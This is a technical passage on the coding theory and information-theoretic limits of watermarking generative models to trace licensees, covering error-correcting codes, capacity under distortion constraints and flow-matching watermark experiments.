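The middle row is the licensing example. A plain hypercube code would misread a licensee number about once in eight attempts. The orthogonal code performs very well but needs 1,024 directions, which training may not be able to write accurately. The random table has an error rate of about a third of a percent with only 32 directions, and searching its 1,024 codewords takes no noticeable time.

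### Is an orthogonal code the best choice?

Orthogonal codewords look ideal in the 5-bit figures, and there is a good theoretical argument for them. Suppose that N s grows in proportion to the message length L and the owner can always add directions. The chapter from EPFL uses a union bound to show that the error of an orthogonal code then tends to zero as L grows, if N s is more than about 2.8 times L. A sharper calculation halves the requirement to 1.39 times L, which is exactly the smallest N s that the information bound allows with unlimited directions. With the hypercube code, the probability of reading the whole message tends to zero as L grows, however large the ratio of N s to L.

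Even so, orthogonal codewords are not quite optimal for short messages. Their average is not zero, and this common part uses energy without helping the detector tell messages apart. Subtracting it gives a *simplex code*, whose codewords are the corners of a regular triangle, tetrahedron or higher-dimensional counterpart. According to slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, a simplex code for M messages has the same error probability with 1/M less energy. With 32 messages, the owner can put the saved 3% back into the signal, which lowers the limit at N s = 50 from 9 errors in a million to 6.

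Negating codewords brings a larger gain. An orthogonal code uses only one end of each axis. Adding −c for every codeword c doubles the number of messages in the same space and gives a *biorthogonal code*. *Theoretical Analysis of Multi-coding with Non-orthogonal Signaling* (2025) cites a result that this arrangement is optimal when there are exactly twice as many signals as dimensions. In 32 dimensions it carries 6 bits instead of 5. Each codeword now has 62 others at the old distance of √2 and one at distance 2, so the error limit at N s = 50 rises from 9 to 18 in a million, which most owners would accept for an additional bit.

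Orthogonal codes have a serious limitation for longer messages. At N s = 1,000 and k = 32, the information bound allows 80 bits, but an orthogonal code carries only 5, with a lower error rate than necessary. More queries would not raise this limit, because the codebook contains only 32 messages. The owner could instead divide the directions into blocks and use a small orthogonal code in each. With 128 directions, four blocks of 32 would carry 20 bits, compared with 7 for a single orthogonal code, although each block would get only a quarter of the energy. Orthogonal codes therefore suit short messages when directions are plentiful, but are a poor choice when the signal is strong enough to carry more bits.

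### What an error-correcting code adds

With N s = 1,000 and a 128-bit message encoded in 128 directions, the information bound is 201 bits, more than the message needs. A plain hypercube code gets each bit wrong with probability 0.26%, so the whole message is recovered correctly only 72% of the time. A better code should be able to use the information that this one leaves unused.

An *error-correcting code* uses only some of the possible sign patterns as codewords, chosen so that any two differ in many places. The smallest number of places in which two codewords differ is the code's *minimum distance*, D. If noise flips t signs, the reading differs from the right codeword in t places and from every other codeword in at least D − t. The right codeword is therefore still the nearest as long as t is less than half of D. This protection requires redundancy, so n signs carry fewer than n message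 bits.

In the example, the plain hypercube code uses all 2^128 sign patterns in its 128 directions, which leaves no room for redundancy. The owner can add redundancy by shortening the message. A Hamming code uses 127 signs for 120 message bits and 7 check bits. Its minimum distance of 3 lets it correct any single wrong sign, which raises the success rate from 72% to 96%. A BCH code (named after Bose, Ray-Chaudhuri and Hocquenghem) with 14 check bits corrects any two wrong signs and succeeds 99.6% of the time.

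Alternatively, the owner can keep all 128 bits and add directions. A BCH code can encode up to 131 bits in 255 signs and correct any 18 errors. Spreading the same total energy over twice as many signs raises the error rate per sign from 0.26% to 2.4%, so a typical reading contains six wrong signs. The detector still recovers the complete message in all but about 15 of every million readings. The message is far more reliable despite the extra sign errors because the codewords are now at least 0.76 apart instead of 0.18.

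Some kinds of redundancy don't help. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare defines a code's advantage over uncoded bits as its *coding gain*, which is L D/n in the present notation. This is the factor by which the code increases the squared distance between nearest codewords when the total energy stays the same. The Hamming code has a gain of 2.8. Writing every bit three times triples both D and n, so the gain is 1, which means no advantage. Repetition helped in the earlier example of a binary channel because each additional symbol came with its own energy.

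How reliably a message can be recovered also depends on how many codewords lie at the minimum distance from each other, and a code with a larger minimum distance may have many more of these nearest neighbours. A later lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare gives a rule of thumb that each doubling of the number of nearest neighbours per message bit reduces the effective coding gain by about 0.2 decibels, equivalent to losing 5% of the signal's energy.

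The same lecture uses the Reed–Muller codes, a family with a simple structure, to show what different compromises can achieve. In 32 directions, the family runs from the 6-bit biorthogonal code to the 32-bit hypercube code, with codes of 16, 26 and 31 bits in between. The table below gives the N s that is enough to recover the whole message 99% of the time. The figures for coded messages come from a union bound, so the true requirement may be slightly lower.

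| Message | Distance between nearest codewords | N s with the code | N s with a plain hypercube code | Least N s under the information bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 bits | 1.41 | 26 | 52 | 10 |
| 16 bits | 1.00 | 71 | 167 | 32 |
| 26 bits | 0.71 | 152 | 294 | 67 |
| 32 bits | 0.35 | 374 | 374 | 96 |

At a given signal strength, a good code therefore cuts the number of queries needed for a 16-bit message by more than half. The coded 16-bit and 26-bit messages still need about twice as many queries as the last column shows, and codes this short can't close that gap completely.

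### Which codebook for which length

A biorthogonal code is the natural choice for messages of up to 6 bits with 32 directions, or up to 8 bits with 128 directions. For longer messages, up to about 20 bits, a random table works well and is easy to set up. This range covers most realistic numbers of licensees. Beyond 20 bits the search takes a lot of computation, and the owner should write signs, as in a hypercube code, and add an error-correcting code. A plain hypercube code makes sense only if the signal is very strong for the length of the message. For a 99% success rate, it needs N s of about 12 per bit at 32 bits and 14 per bit at 128 bits. The total for a 128-bit message is about 1,830, while the BCH code with 255 signs needs less than 1,000.

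These recommendations assume that all errors come from noise that more queries would reduce. Error-correcting codes may matter even more for errors that queries cannot reduce, such as those in Wang's 128-bit test, where about 3% of the signs were wrong. A decoder corrects both kinds of error in the same way. A BCH code with 127 signs and 64 message bits would halve the length of the message but correct up to ten errors. At a 3% error rate, it would fail in fewer than 2 of every 1,000 marked copies if errors were independent and equally common in every copy, which is an optimistic assumption. Wang did not test such a code.

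Doubling the number of directions is the better option against ordinary noise, but it might prevent recovery here. If the training error in each direction stayed the same while the signal weakened, an average of about 23 of the 255 signs (9%) would be wrong, and the code corrects only 18. An owner should therefore measure the errors in trained copies before choosing a code.

### A long code spread over many triggers

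The most developed use of these ideas in a black-box model watermark is by Fei, Tondi and Barni (2025), in *High payload robust watermarking of generative models with multiple triggers*. They mark image generators of the StyleGAN family with messages of up to 8,192 bits, far longer than those in the examples above. Before embedding a message, they encode it with a *polar code*, which turns it into more than 100,000 coded bits, at least 12 for every message bit.

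A polar code repeats one small step, which takes two bits, a and b, and sends a + b (counting 1 + 1 as 0) and b. To find a, the decoder needs both received values to be right, so a is less reliable than a bit sent alone. Once the decoder knows a, each received value gives separate evidence about b, so b is more reliable. Repeating the step on its own outputs makes these differences grow, until some input positions are almost certain to be decoded correctly and most others are almost useless. The encoder puts the message in the most reliable positions and fills the rest with zeros, which the decoder knows in advance.

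*Reject and Report* (2026), which marks generated images, is an extreme case. It places 128 message bits and 24 check bits in the 152 most reliable of 16,384 positions, after 14 rounds of the small step. The rate is 0.0093, so more than 99% of the positions carry zeros.

Low-rate codes can tolerate many errors. If coded bits flip independently, the formula for the binary symmetric channel shows that an ideal code with 12 coded bits per message bit could work even when about a third of the coded bits came back wrong. At the rate of *Reject and Report*, an ideal code could tolerate about 44% wrong bits. No code can tolerate more than half. For deliberate attacks, Francati, Goonatilake and colleagues (2025) show in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* that no binary scheme remains robust once an attacker can change more than half of the encoded bits. Real polar codes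 tolerate fewer errors than ideal codes, but long ones come closer to the ideal than the short codes in the table.

The difficulty is getting 100,000 coded bits into the generator. Fei and colleagues split them into chunks and train the model to associate each chunk with a different triggering input, so each trigger has to carry only its own share. The marked generators kept a peak signal-to-noise ratio above 37 decibels, or a typical pixel error of less than 4 brightness levels out of 255. Fei and colleagues also report that the polar codes made the messages more robust to fine-tuning and pruning.

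In *Robust and Large-Payload DNN Watermarking via Fixed, Distribution-Optimized, Weights*, Tondi, Costanzo and Barni (2022) present a scheme that lets the owner choose between a longer message and a more robust one by changing the code's rate. They describe this choice as part of a triangle of robustness, message length and unobtrusiveness, in which improving one usually worsens another. A better code improves the available compromises, but the owner still has to choose one.

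Using many triggers carries a risk of exposure that coding theory does not account for. *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (2023) argues that a black-box scheme should use as few triggers as possible, because the owner reveals each trigger to the operator of a suspect service by sending it. The operator can then train the model to give random answers to it, ignore it, or pass it to a different model. When a message is split into chunks, reading all of it exposes every trigger. Because the chunks belong to a single coded message, redundancy may let the decoder fill in a few lost ones, but an operator who has seen every trigger can spoil them all before the next reading.

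## Limits when the message travels in generated text or images

A detector that reads the message from ordinary text or images exposes no triggers, because the owner can send the suspect service the same requests as any customer. But the detector has access only to the model's output, so the message has to be encoded in choices that the model would otherwise make at random. If the model gives one next word a probability of 1, that word cannot carry any part of the message unless the watermark changes it.

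A watermark can be built into the model's weights or into the software that samples from the model. The limits below apply to both, because they concern how much can be learned from the finished output.

### Side information

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then draws one. The *embedder* is whatever controls these draws so that the tokens encode the message. It has the probabilities before it picks a token, whereas the detector usually has only the token. In information theory, a channel's changing condition is its *state*, and knowledge of the state is *side information*.

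Side information can help even if only the sender has it. Suppose a memory chip stores bits in pairs of cells, and one cell in each pair is stuck at 0 or 1 at random. Only the writer can test which cell is stuck. The writer stores a 0 by making the two cells equal and a 1 by making them different, which is always possible by setting the working cell, and the reader recovers the bit by comparing the cells. The chip holds one bit per pair, the same as if the reader also knew which cells were stuck.

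Gel'fand and Pinsker (1980), in *Coding for Channels with Random Parameters*, found the capacity of channels of this kind:

C = max [ I(U; Y) − I(U; S) ]

Here S is the state, Y is what the decoder receives, and U is a codeword symbol that the encoder chooses knowing S. The maximum is over all ways of choosing U based on S and the transmitted symbol based on U and S.

The encoder prepares many codewords for each message and uses one that fits the state. For a block of n symbols, it needs about 2^(n I(U;S)) codewords per message to have a good chance of finding one that fits. The decoder can distinguish about 2^(n I(U;Y)) codewords in total. Dividing the total by the number per message leaves about 2^(n [I(U;Y) − I(U;S)]) messages, or I(U;Y) − I(U;S) bits per symbol, which is the formula. In the memory chip, the reader sees two bits per pair, and fitting the stuck cell uses one of them.

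The formula assumes that the encoder has access to the states of the whole block before it writes anything, which is not true of a program that writes one token at a time.

### Costa's result, and when a watermark resembles it

Costa (1983), in *Writing on Dirty Paper*, applied the formula to a Gaussian channel with interference:

Y = X + S + Z

The encoder knows the interference S in advance but not the noise Z. If the signal X has power P and the noise has variance σ², the capacity is

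C = (1/2) log₂(1 + P/σ²)

This is the capacity of the same channel without any interference, however strong S is. The title compares the channel to a sheet of paper covered in dirt that the writer can see but the reader cannot tell from ink. Costa's encoder picks a codeword that already lies close to a fixed fraction, P/(P + σ²), of the interference and sends only the difference. It could not simply cancel the interference, because cancelling strong interference would take more power than the encoder has.

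A watermark resembles this case when the embedder adds a small change to real-valued content that it already has in full. Marking a finished picture comes close, with the picture as the interference. Wang's flow-matching scheme is partly similar because it adds a push to a clean velocity that the owner can compute. However, the push is the same at every point, regardless of the clean velocity, so that velocity remains noise for the detector. To benefit from Costa's result, the owner would have to fix the detector's queries in advance and train a different push at each one, which would in effect make those queries triggers.

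Generated text is further from Costa's channel. He, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs* that these classical results don't cover marking during generation. The embedder produces the text itself rather than slightly altering a finished text, and the quality limit applies to the distribution it samples from.

### ArcMark's channel

*ArcMark* gives a capacity for this situation. The model has a next-token distribution q at each step, which the embedder learns only when that step arrives and the decoder never learns. The two also share a random value R, which both compute from the secret key and the preceding tokens. A scheme is *distortion-free* if, for every message m and every token x,

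E_R[ P(x | R, m) ] = q(x)

That is, averaged over the shared randomness, each token appears exactly as often as in the unmarked model.

The embedder cannot plan ahead, so the most it can do at each step is follow an instruction W that specifies a token for every distribution that might come up. The capacity is the largest amount of information that the token X reveals about the instruction:

C = max I(W; X)

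The maximum is taken over all sets of instructions and their probabilities for which a randomly drawn instruction produces each token x with probability q(x), for every q. The proof assumes that the distributions at different steps are drawn independently from the same source.

Take a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, the model offers one of the three possible pairs, each equally often, and would choose either token of the pair with probability 1/2. Two instructions are enough:

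| Pair on offer | Instruction 1: take the earlier letter | Instruction 2: take the later letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B | A | B |
| A, C | A | C |
| B, C | B | C |

A shared coin flip decides which instruction stands for a 0 and which for a 1. Each token of a pair therefore appears half the time on average, so the scheme is distortion-free. An A means the embedder followed instruction 1, and a C means it followed instruction 2. A B is equally likely under both, so it gives the decoder no information. One token in three is a B, so the capacity is 2/3 of a bit per token. The entropies give the same result, since H(X) is 1.585 bits and H(X|W) is 0.918 bits, a difference of 0.667. A decoder that also knew which pair was offered could read a full bit from every token.

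A larger vocabulary makes the ambiguity worse. If the model still offers two equally likely tokens at a time but draws them from a very large vocabulary, the capacity falls to about 0.279 bits per token. A ten-bit licensee number would then take at least 36 tokens, compared with 15 for the three-token vocabulary and 10 for a decoder that knew the pairs. Shannon's theorem guarantees these rates only for long messages, so a short one needs more tokens.

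The practical scheme in *ArcMark* extends the idea of earlier and later letters to a circle, arranging the vocabulary around it in a secret order that changes at every step. A codeword symbol and a shared random shift determine a target point, and the embedder favours tokens near that point as far as the distortion-free condition allows. Each symbol depends on the whole message, as in the error-correcting codes above, so the decoder must compare the text with the codeword of every possible message. The scheme reaches capacity for the two-token distributions. On real text it recovers several bytes from a few hundred tokens, but nobody has calculated the capacity for distributions as varied as those of a real language model.

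### When the embedder can look ahead

Some newer models work on several tokens at once. A diffusion language model, for example, fills in a block of text over repeated passes. In *Covert Multi-bit LLM Watermarking*, Guo, Kann and colleagues (2026) assume that the embedder has the token distributions for a whole block before it chooses any token. The Gel'fand–Pinsker formula then applies, with the distributions as the state S and the token X as the decoder's observation. The tokens must also keep their original relationship to the distributions.

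For two equally likely tokens from a large vocabulary, the rate rises from 0.279 to 0.5 bits per token. The method is the same as for the memory chip. The embedder divides the vocabulary into two halves, with tokens from one half standing for 0 and tokens from the other for 1. It can choose the bit if the two tokens are in different halves; otherwise the bit is stuck. About half the pairs leave a choice, and an embedder that sees the stuck positions in advance can use every position that isn't stuck.

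Without looking ahead, the embedder would write the wrong bit in half of the stuck positions, or a quarter of all positions, and the same division would carry only 0.19 bits per token. With a vocabulary of three tokens, this method's rate is 2/3 with or without looking ahead.

To reach the higher rate in the large-vocabulary example, the owner and the detector need half a bit of fresh secret key for every token. The detector must also know, for each block, which distributions can occur and how the embedder responds to them. Guo and colleagues describe this level of access as lying between full access to the model and purely black-box reading. Their watermark also distorts the output, though the distortion tends to zero as the blocks get longer.

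Most language models still generate one token at a time. *ArcMark* notes that to look ahead, an embedder would have to run such a model once for every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with the number of tokens ahead.

### How much one token can carry

A detector that knows the next-token distributions can extract more information from each token. An owner who queries a suspect service can often estimate these distributions, because they wrote the prompts and can run the clean model on the same prompt and preceding text. The estimates will be somewhat wrong if the service adds hidden instructions, samples differently or has fine-tuned the model.

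*QuantileMark* (Zhu, Huang and Wan, 2026) uses this kind of access. The tokens can be laid side by side on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability. Ordinary sampling draws a random point on the line and returns the token that covers it. QuantileMark divides the line into M equal bins, uses the message symbol and the key to select one, and draws the point at random within it. If every bin is equally likely, each token appears with its normal probability.

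The detector sees the token but not the point. A likely token covers a long stretch of the line, so it says little about the bin. Suppose that a token of probability p appears. No bin is longer than 1/M, so no bin can account for more than a share 1/(Mp) of the token's stretch. At least log₂(Mp) bits of uncertainty about the bin therefore remain, out of the original log₂ M. The difference is the most that the token can reveal:

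log₂ M − log₂(Mp) = log₂(1/p)

This quantity is the token's *surprisal*, which is 1 bit for a token of probability 1/2 and 0.15 bits for one of probability 0.9. A token also cannot reveal more than the log₂ M bits that the symbol contains.

For example, suppose that the model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, and that there are four equal bins. The most likely token covers three bins completely and a fifth of the last one. Seeing it reveals 0.18 bits about the bin, less than its surprisal of 0.32 bits. Each of the other tokens lies entirely in the last bin and reveals the full 2 bits, but together they appear only one time in five. The average is 0.54 bits per token. With 20 bins, every boundary between tokens would fall on a boundary between bins, and the average would rise to 1.02 bits, which is the entropy of the distribution.

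Adding more bins cannot raise the average above the entropy, because entropy is average surprisal. When a model strongly prefers one continuation, its output can therefore carry few message bits, even if the detector has all the information the embedder had.

### The information profile and the cost of extraction

Li and colleagues, in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, extend this accounting from one token to a whole text. Their *information profile* records how much each token adds to what the earlier tokens have already revealed about the message M:

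ν(t) = I(M; X_t | X₁, …, X_{t−1})

The sum of ν(t) over all tokens is the mutual information between the message and the text, given the keys, which the decoder has.

The dependence on earlier tokens is essential. Suppose a model writes two fair coin flips, and a one-bit message determines whether they are equal or different. The first flip reveals nothing about the message, so ν(1) = 0, but the second, combined with the first, reveals it completely, so ν(2) = 1 bit. A detector that examined each flip separately would see only fair coins and could not find the message.

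For a distortion-free scheme, the text as a whole has the same distribution as unmarked text once one averages over the keys. It therefore has the same entropy, and it cannot reveal more about the message than that. If the model's entropy rate is h bits per token, n tokens reveal at most about n h bits. Extracting a message of L bits therefore takes at least about

L / h

tokens. A 32-bit message at 2 bits per token needs at least 16 tokens, and a ten-bit licensee number needs at least 5. At 0.1 bits per token, which a very predictable text might have, the same messages need at least 320 and 100 tokens.

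Li and colleagues also prove that a scheme can come close to this limit. It gives every possible message its own key, a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1. To embed a message, the sampler uses the numbers from that message's list in place of its usual random points on the line of tokens. The decoder runs the model with every list and looks for one that reproduces the text exactly. A wrong list does so with a probability equal to the probability of the text itself. A typical text of n tokens has a probability of about 2^(−n h), so wrong matches become rare once n h is comfortably larger than L. (The decoder also declines to answer if the text is too predictable, which matters most for naming users.)

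In their example, a source emits one of two symbols with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, which gives an entropy rate of 0.469 bits per symbol. Distinguishing 2^32 users then takes about 68 symbols, plus about nine more to guard against false matches.

These figures assume that the decoder knows the model's exact distributions and all the keys, and that it receives the text unedited. One inserted word would shift the remaining text against the list of numbers, and the decoder would find no match. The figures also assume that the source is stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that its statistics do not change over time and that one long text is representative of them. It is an open question how many tokens a distortion-free scheme needs if it must also survive edits, but the lower limit of L/h still applies because editing the text cannot add information about the message.

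The limit grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas the velocity detector's information eventually grew only with the logarithm of the number of queries, because each query measured the same codeword again. In a scheme such as *ArcMark*, each new context gives a new codeword symbol, so the tokens act more like separate triggers. The owner can get more information by asking for text that leaves the model many choices, such as a story rather than the capital of France. Repeating a prompt helps less, because the answer starts from the same context and shared randomness.

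### How the quality rule sets the capacity

So far, "undistorted" has meant undistorted on average over the keys. *SIMPLEMARK* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a stricter rule, under which the watermark must leave the next-token distribution unchanged for every key and every message. The capacity is then zero, because the token has the same distribution whatever the message is and so carries no information about it.

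They therefore allow a small change for every key, with a budget δ. If δ is the total variation distance in its usual form, the embedder can move at most a share δ of the probability from some tokens to others. Suppose that the model offers two equally likely tokens and that the detector knows which two. The best the embedder can do is raise the probability of one token to 1/2 + δ for a 0, and of the other for a 1. This is a binary symmetric channel with error rate 1/2 − δ, and its capacity follows from the earlier formula:

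| Quality rule | Capacity in bits per token | Least number of tokens for ten bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly undistorted for every key | 0 | impossible |
| At most 5% of the probability moved, for every key | 0.0072 | 1,384 |
| At most 10% of the probability moved, for every key | 0.029 | 345 |
| Undistorted on average over keys | 1 | 10 |

Halving a small budget cuts the capacity to about a quarter, the same relation as between amplitude and information in a weak Gaussian signal.

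Li and colleagues measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to encode marked text with a code designed for unmarked text. If this divergence is at most Δ per token, n tokens carry at most nΔ bits of information about the message. The embedder reaches this limit in the table's 10% case, where the divergence and the information conveyed are both 0.029 bits per token.

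A quality requirement can also allow only a few tokens to change, each by any amount. If m tokens may change and the vocabulary has q tokens, the limit is m log₂ q bits. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 could then carry about 15.6 bits, more than enough for a licensee number, but the number would be openly visible in the text and a single edit could remove it.

The difference between one key and the average over keys matters a lot for a model watermark, because each of the 1,000 firms has a copy with one fixed key and never sees the average. In the three-token example, a given key, message and context always lead to the same choice from a pair, so a firm that sent the same prompt 20 times would get the same first token every time. A clean model would do that in about two of every million sets of 20, so a firm that knew the normal probabilities would soon notice the mark. The high capacity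 under averaging therefore carries a risk of exposure that the capacity formula leaves out. An owner who wants each copy to pass such a test has to accept the much lower rates in the middle of the table.

### Whether better shared randomness raises the limit

Shared randomness makes a positive capacity possible under the averaging rule. For zero-bit detection, He et al. determine whether the owner can gain more by designing that randomness carefully. They compare randomness drawn from a fixed distribution, such as uniform random numbers, with randomness whose distribution the owner can optimise together with the embedder and the detector. The detector must keep its false-positive rate at or below α for any unmarked text, including human-written text.

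The lowest possible miss rate is the same in both cases, at least if the fixed randomness is continuous. For a distortion-free scheme it is

Σ max(0, q(x) − α)

where q(x) is the model's probability of the complete text x and the sum is over all possible texts. The reason is that any one text may trigger the detector for at most a share α of the random values, since the same text could come from an unmarked source. If the model writes that text with a probability above α, the detector has to miss the excess.

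Suppose a model answers a question with the word "Paris" 90% of the time, and each of its other answers has a probability below 1%. With α at 1%, every distortion-free scheme misses at least 89% of the marked answers. Moving 5 percentage points of probability from "Paris" to other answers would lower this minimum to 84%. For a long and varied text, no single version has a probability near α, so the minimum is zero.

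Optimising the shared randomness allows a fixed detector that does not need the model's distribution, whereas the optimal detectors for fixed randomness do need it. This would help an owner who cannot reproduce the suspect service's settings. With discrete fixed randomness, the lowest miss rate is attainable only under certain conditions. The analysis does not cover message length, but it gives no reason to expect that a better source of randomness would make up for predictable text.

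### Images chosen from unmodified candidates

The owner of an image generator can mark its output without changing the generator, by choosing which pictures to return. Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir (2026), in *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models*, generate several candidates for each request. A neural network reduces each candidate to a short code that describes its content, and the secret key determines a score between 0 and 1 for each code. The selection rule favours high scores, but averaged over keys, every candidate is equally likely to be chosen. The detector computes a picture's score without access to the generator.

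This selection happens outside the weights, so a licensee who runs the model could skip it. It would suit an owner who generates the pictures for all 1,000 firms, using one key per firm, and suspects that a service is reselling one firm's access.

Any scheme of this kind has a ceiling on detection. Let J be the number of independent candidates per picture. The detector can recognise the returned picture only if it would recognise at least one of the candidates. Each candidate on its own is an ordinary unmarked picture, which the detector flags at its false-positive rate. The probability that it flags at least one of the J candidates is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, so

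detection rate ≤ J × false-positive rate

With 32 candidates and a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector finds at most 32% of marked pictures. At a false-positive rate of one in a million, finding half of them would take at least 500,000 candidates per picture. These limits hold for any neural network or scoring rule.

The same reasoning gives a limit on message length. Selecting from J candidates can make any picture at most J times as likely as before, so one picture can provide at most log₂ J bits of information about the message. With 32 candidates, the limit is 5 bits, so a ten-bit licensee number needs at least two pictures.

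A detector that judges several pictures from one source together is not bound by the limit for single pictures. With B pictures, the owner could have returned any of J^B combinations of candidates, so the factor J becomes J^B. For five pictures with 32 candidates each, this factor is about 34 million, which is too large to restrict detection in practice. The owner needs to generate only 160 candidates to reach it.

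A high ceiling does not guarantee good detection, but Yossef and colleagues also prove that pooling works. Their detector averages the scores of the B pictures and compares the average with a threshold τ. If unmarked pictures have an expected score μ₀ below τ, the false-positive rate for the batch is at most

exp(−2B(τ − μ₀)²)

The same formula bounds the miss rate when the distance is measured from τ up to the expected score of marked pictures. Both error rates therefore fall exponentially as B grows. With ideal scores, unmarked pictures average 0.5, and marked ones average about 0.96 in the configuration with 32 candidates. If τ is halfway between these averages, the formula bounds both error rates at about 0.5% with 50 pictures and at less than 0.003% with 100.

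This limit is conservative. In tests with Stable Diffusion 2.1 at a false-positive rate of 20%, the detection rate rose from 92% for single pictures to 99.9% for batches of five. The guarantee requires independently generated pictures and a key for which the two expected scores lie on opposite sides of the threshold. The proof that the scheme is undistorted on average does not ensure that every key separates the scores this way, so the owner should check each firm's key before using it.

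## Experiments that read messages from flow-matching models

According to the noise formulas, a plain hypercube code with enough directions could reliably carry about 250 bits, given 4,096 queries and the signal strength measured on trained models. Real models carried far fewer. Wang read every 32-bit message correctly, but recovery became less reliable at 64 bits and collapsed at 96.

All of these experiments come from one author, who has published the code. They require a service that exposes velocities. Wang's example is a host that lets customers run their own solver (the program that follows the velocity field) or train another model from the velocities. The results below do not apply to the many services that return only finished output.

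### Short messages in eight settings

Wang watermarked eight combinations of generator and data, from a small network that draws handwritten digits to Stable Diffusion 3.5, a large image generator from Stability AI. For each combination, Wang made five copies and embedded a different 32-bit message in each, encoded as a hypercube codeword with k = 32. The detector then read each copy 20 times, or 40 times for CIFAR-10.

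| Generator | Data | Queries per reading | Messages recovered | Quality ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small image network | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 4,096 | 100% | 1.04 |
| U-Net | MNIST | 4,096 | 100% | 1.01 |
| U-Net | CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures) | 4,096 | 100% | 1.03 |
| U-Net | CelebA-64 (faces) | 4,096 | 100% | 1.04 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Compressed images | 256 | 100% | 0.99 |
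| Small audio network | FMA (music recordings) | 4,096 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Audio transformer | FMA | 4,096 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stable Audio 3 | FMA | 4,096 | 100% | 0.93 |

None of the 900 readings failed. But repeated readings of one copy mostly test the query noise, and a training failure would show up only in another copy, so the failure rate should be estimated from the 40 copies. If those were a random sample, zero failures would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 7%, at 95% confidence. In the licensing example, that would be 70 of the 1,000 copies, although the owner could find them by reading every copy before release. Each setting had only five copies, so the same calculation for a single setting excludes only failure rates above 45%.

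The quality ratio compares collections of marked and clean output. A separate network reduces each picture or recording to a list of features, and the *Fréchet distance* measures how far the averages and covariances of those features are from those of a reference collection. The ratio is the marked model's distance divided by the clean model's, so 1.04 means 4% further from the reference. For Stable Audio, the additional training used recordings from the same archive as the reference and may have moved the output slightly towards it, so the ratio of 0.93 is not evidence that a watermark improves music.

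Differences of a few percent between the ratios in the table mean little, because each ratio was computed from only 500 samples. That is too few to estimate the covariance of the 2,048 features that such comparisons usually take from an image network.

The ratio can also miss changes to individual pictures. Wang embedded the same 32-bit messages in the CIFAR-10 model first by retraining all the weights, then by using *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes most of the weights and trains small correction matrices, and also training a few selected layers. The quality ratios were 1.006 for full retraining and 1.030 for LoRA. But when the clean and marked models started from the same noise, their pictures differed by 0.17% of the clean images' energy after full retraining and by 1.44% with LoRA, more than eight times as much. For comparison, using a different numerical method to follow the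 clean model's field changes the pictures by 0.013%.

### Fewer queries and larger codebooks

A short message needs far fewer than 4,096 queries. Wang recovered a five-bit message, encoded as an orthogonal codeword in one CIFAR-10 copy, every time with 32 queries. This agrees with the union bound. If the signal-to-noise ratio s of one query was about 1.1, as estimated earlier for the models with 128 directions, then 32 queries give an N s of about 35, and the orthogonal code should fail in at most 0.05% of readings. The information bound would require about 7 queries for five bits, so 32 is within a factor of five of the minimum.

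Embedding five bits also took few training steps. The earliest saved version from which the detector recovered all the messages had been trained for 30 steps and had a quality ratio of 1.08. This speed matters to an owner who has to repeat the training for 1,000 firms.

The 256 queries for Stable Diffusion 3.5 are harder to compare with the rest because Wang aimed for a signal strength of 3.0 in the final phase of training, twice the 1.5 used for CIFAR-10. At equal noise, doubling the signal strength has the same effect as using four times as many queries.

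Wang also tested random codebooks in 32 dimensions, using messages of 5, 8, 12, 16, 18 and 20 bits and 4,096 queries per reading. The detector recovered every message in every trial. A ten-bit licensee number is well within this range. The quality ratio did not rise with message length and was lowest (0.99) at 20 bits.

The margin between the right codeword's score and the highest wrong codeword's score did shrink, from 0.478 at 5 bits to 0.197 at 20 bits. The geometry of random vectors explains this almost exactly. If the fitted strength was about 1.47, as in the main CIFAR-10 models, the averaged signal has a length of 0.73, which is also the right codeword's expected score. A wrong codeword's expected score is 0.73 times the cosine of its angle to the right one. In 32 dimensions, the closest of 31 random wrong codewords typically has a cosine of 0.35, and the closest of a million has a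 cosine of 0.73. The expected margins are therefore 0.48 at 5 bits and 0.20 at 20 bits.

So training added no visible difficulty of its own as the codebook grew. This makes sense because each copy has to learn only one direction, however many other messages exist. Full recovery at 20 bits does not show where the channel's limit is, because with s at 1.1 the remaining margin is about 25 times the noise in the difference between the two scores, and the information bound would allow a 20-bit message to be read from about 40 queries.

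### From 64 to 128 bits

For longer messages, Wang went back to hypercube codes, now with 128 secret directions, and embedded five messages at each of three lengths. The detector read each copy 40 times with 4,096 queries. The last two columns are calculated from the measured bit accuracy.

| Message length | Bit accuracy | Message recovery | Average wrong bits per reading | Recovery if bit errors are independent |
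| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 bits | 99.90% | 93.5% | 0.06 | 93.8% |
| 96 bits | 98.18% | 16.0% | 1.7 | 17.1% |
| 128 bits | 97.07% | 1.0% | 3.8 | 2.2% |

Bit accuracy is high throughout, but at 128 bits the detector almost never recovers the whole message. Independent bit errors are enough to produce this pattern. At 96 bits, where bit accuracy is 98.18%, independent errors would allow full recovery in 0.9818^96, or 17.1%, of cases, close to the measured 16.0%.

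This agreement suggests that the errors are not concentrated in a few very bad readings, but it does not distinguish query noise from errors that training left in the model. The formula would give the same average if each bit of a given copy were either always right or always wrong, as long as the wrong ones were scattered at random among the bits and copies.

Results varied widely between copies, so whether an owner can read a long message depends heavily on how the training of that particular copy turned out. Wang gives only the mean and standard deviation over the five copies, but each copy was read 40 times, so very few combinations of whole-number success counts fit. Only one combination fits at 96 bits, with the detector recovering the message in 24 of 40 readings of one copy, 7 of another, 1 of a third and none of the remaining two. At 128 bits it succeeded twice in 200 readings, both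 times on the same copy. Even at 64 bits, it read two or three copies perfectly but failed in eight or nine of the 40 readings of the worst copy.

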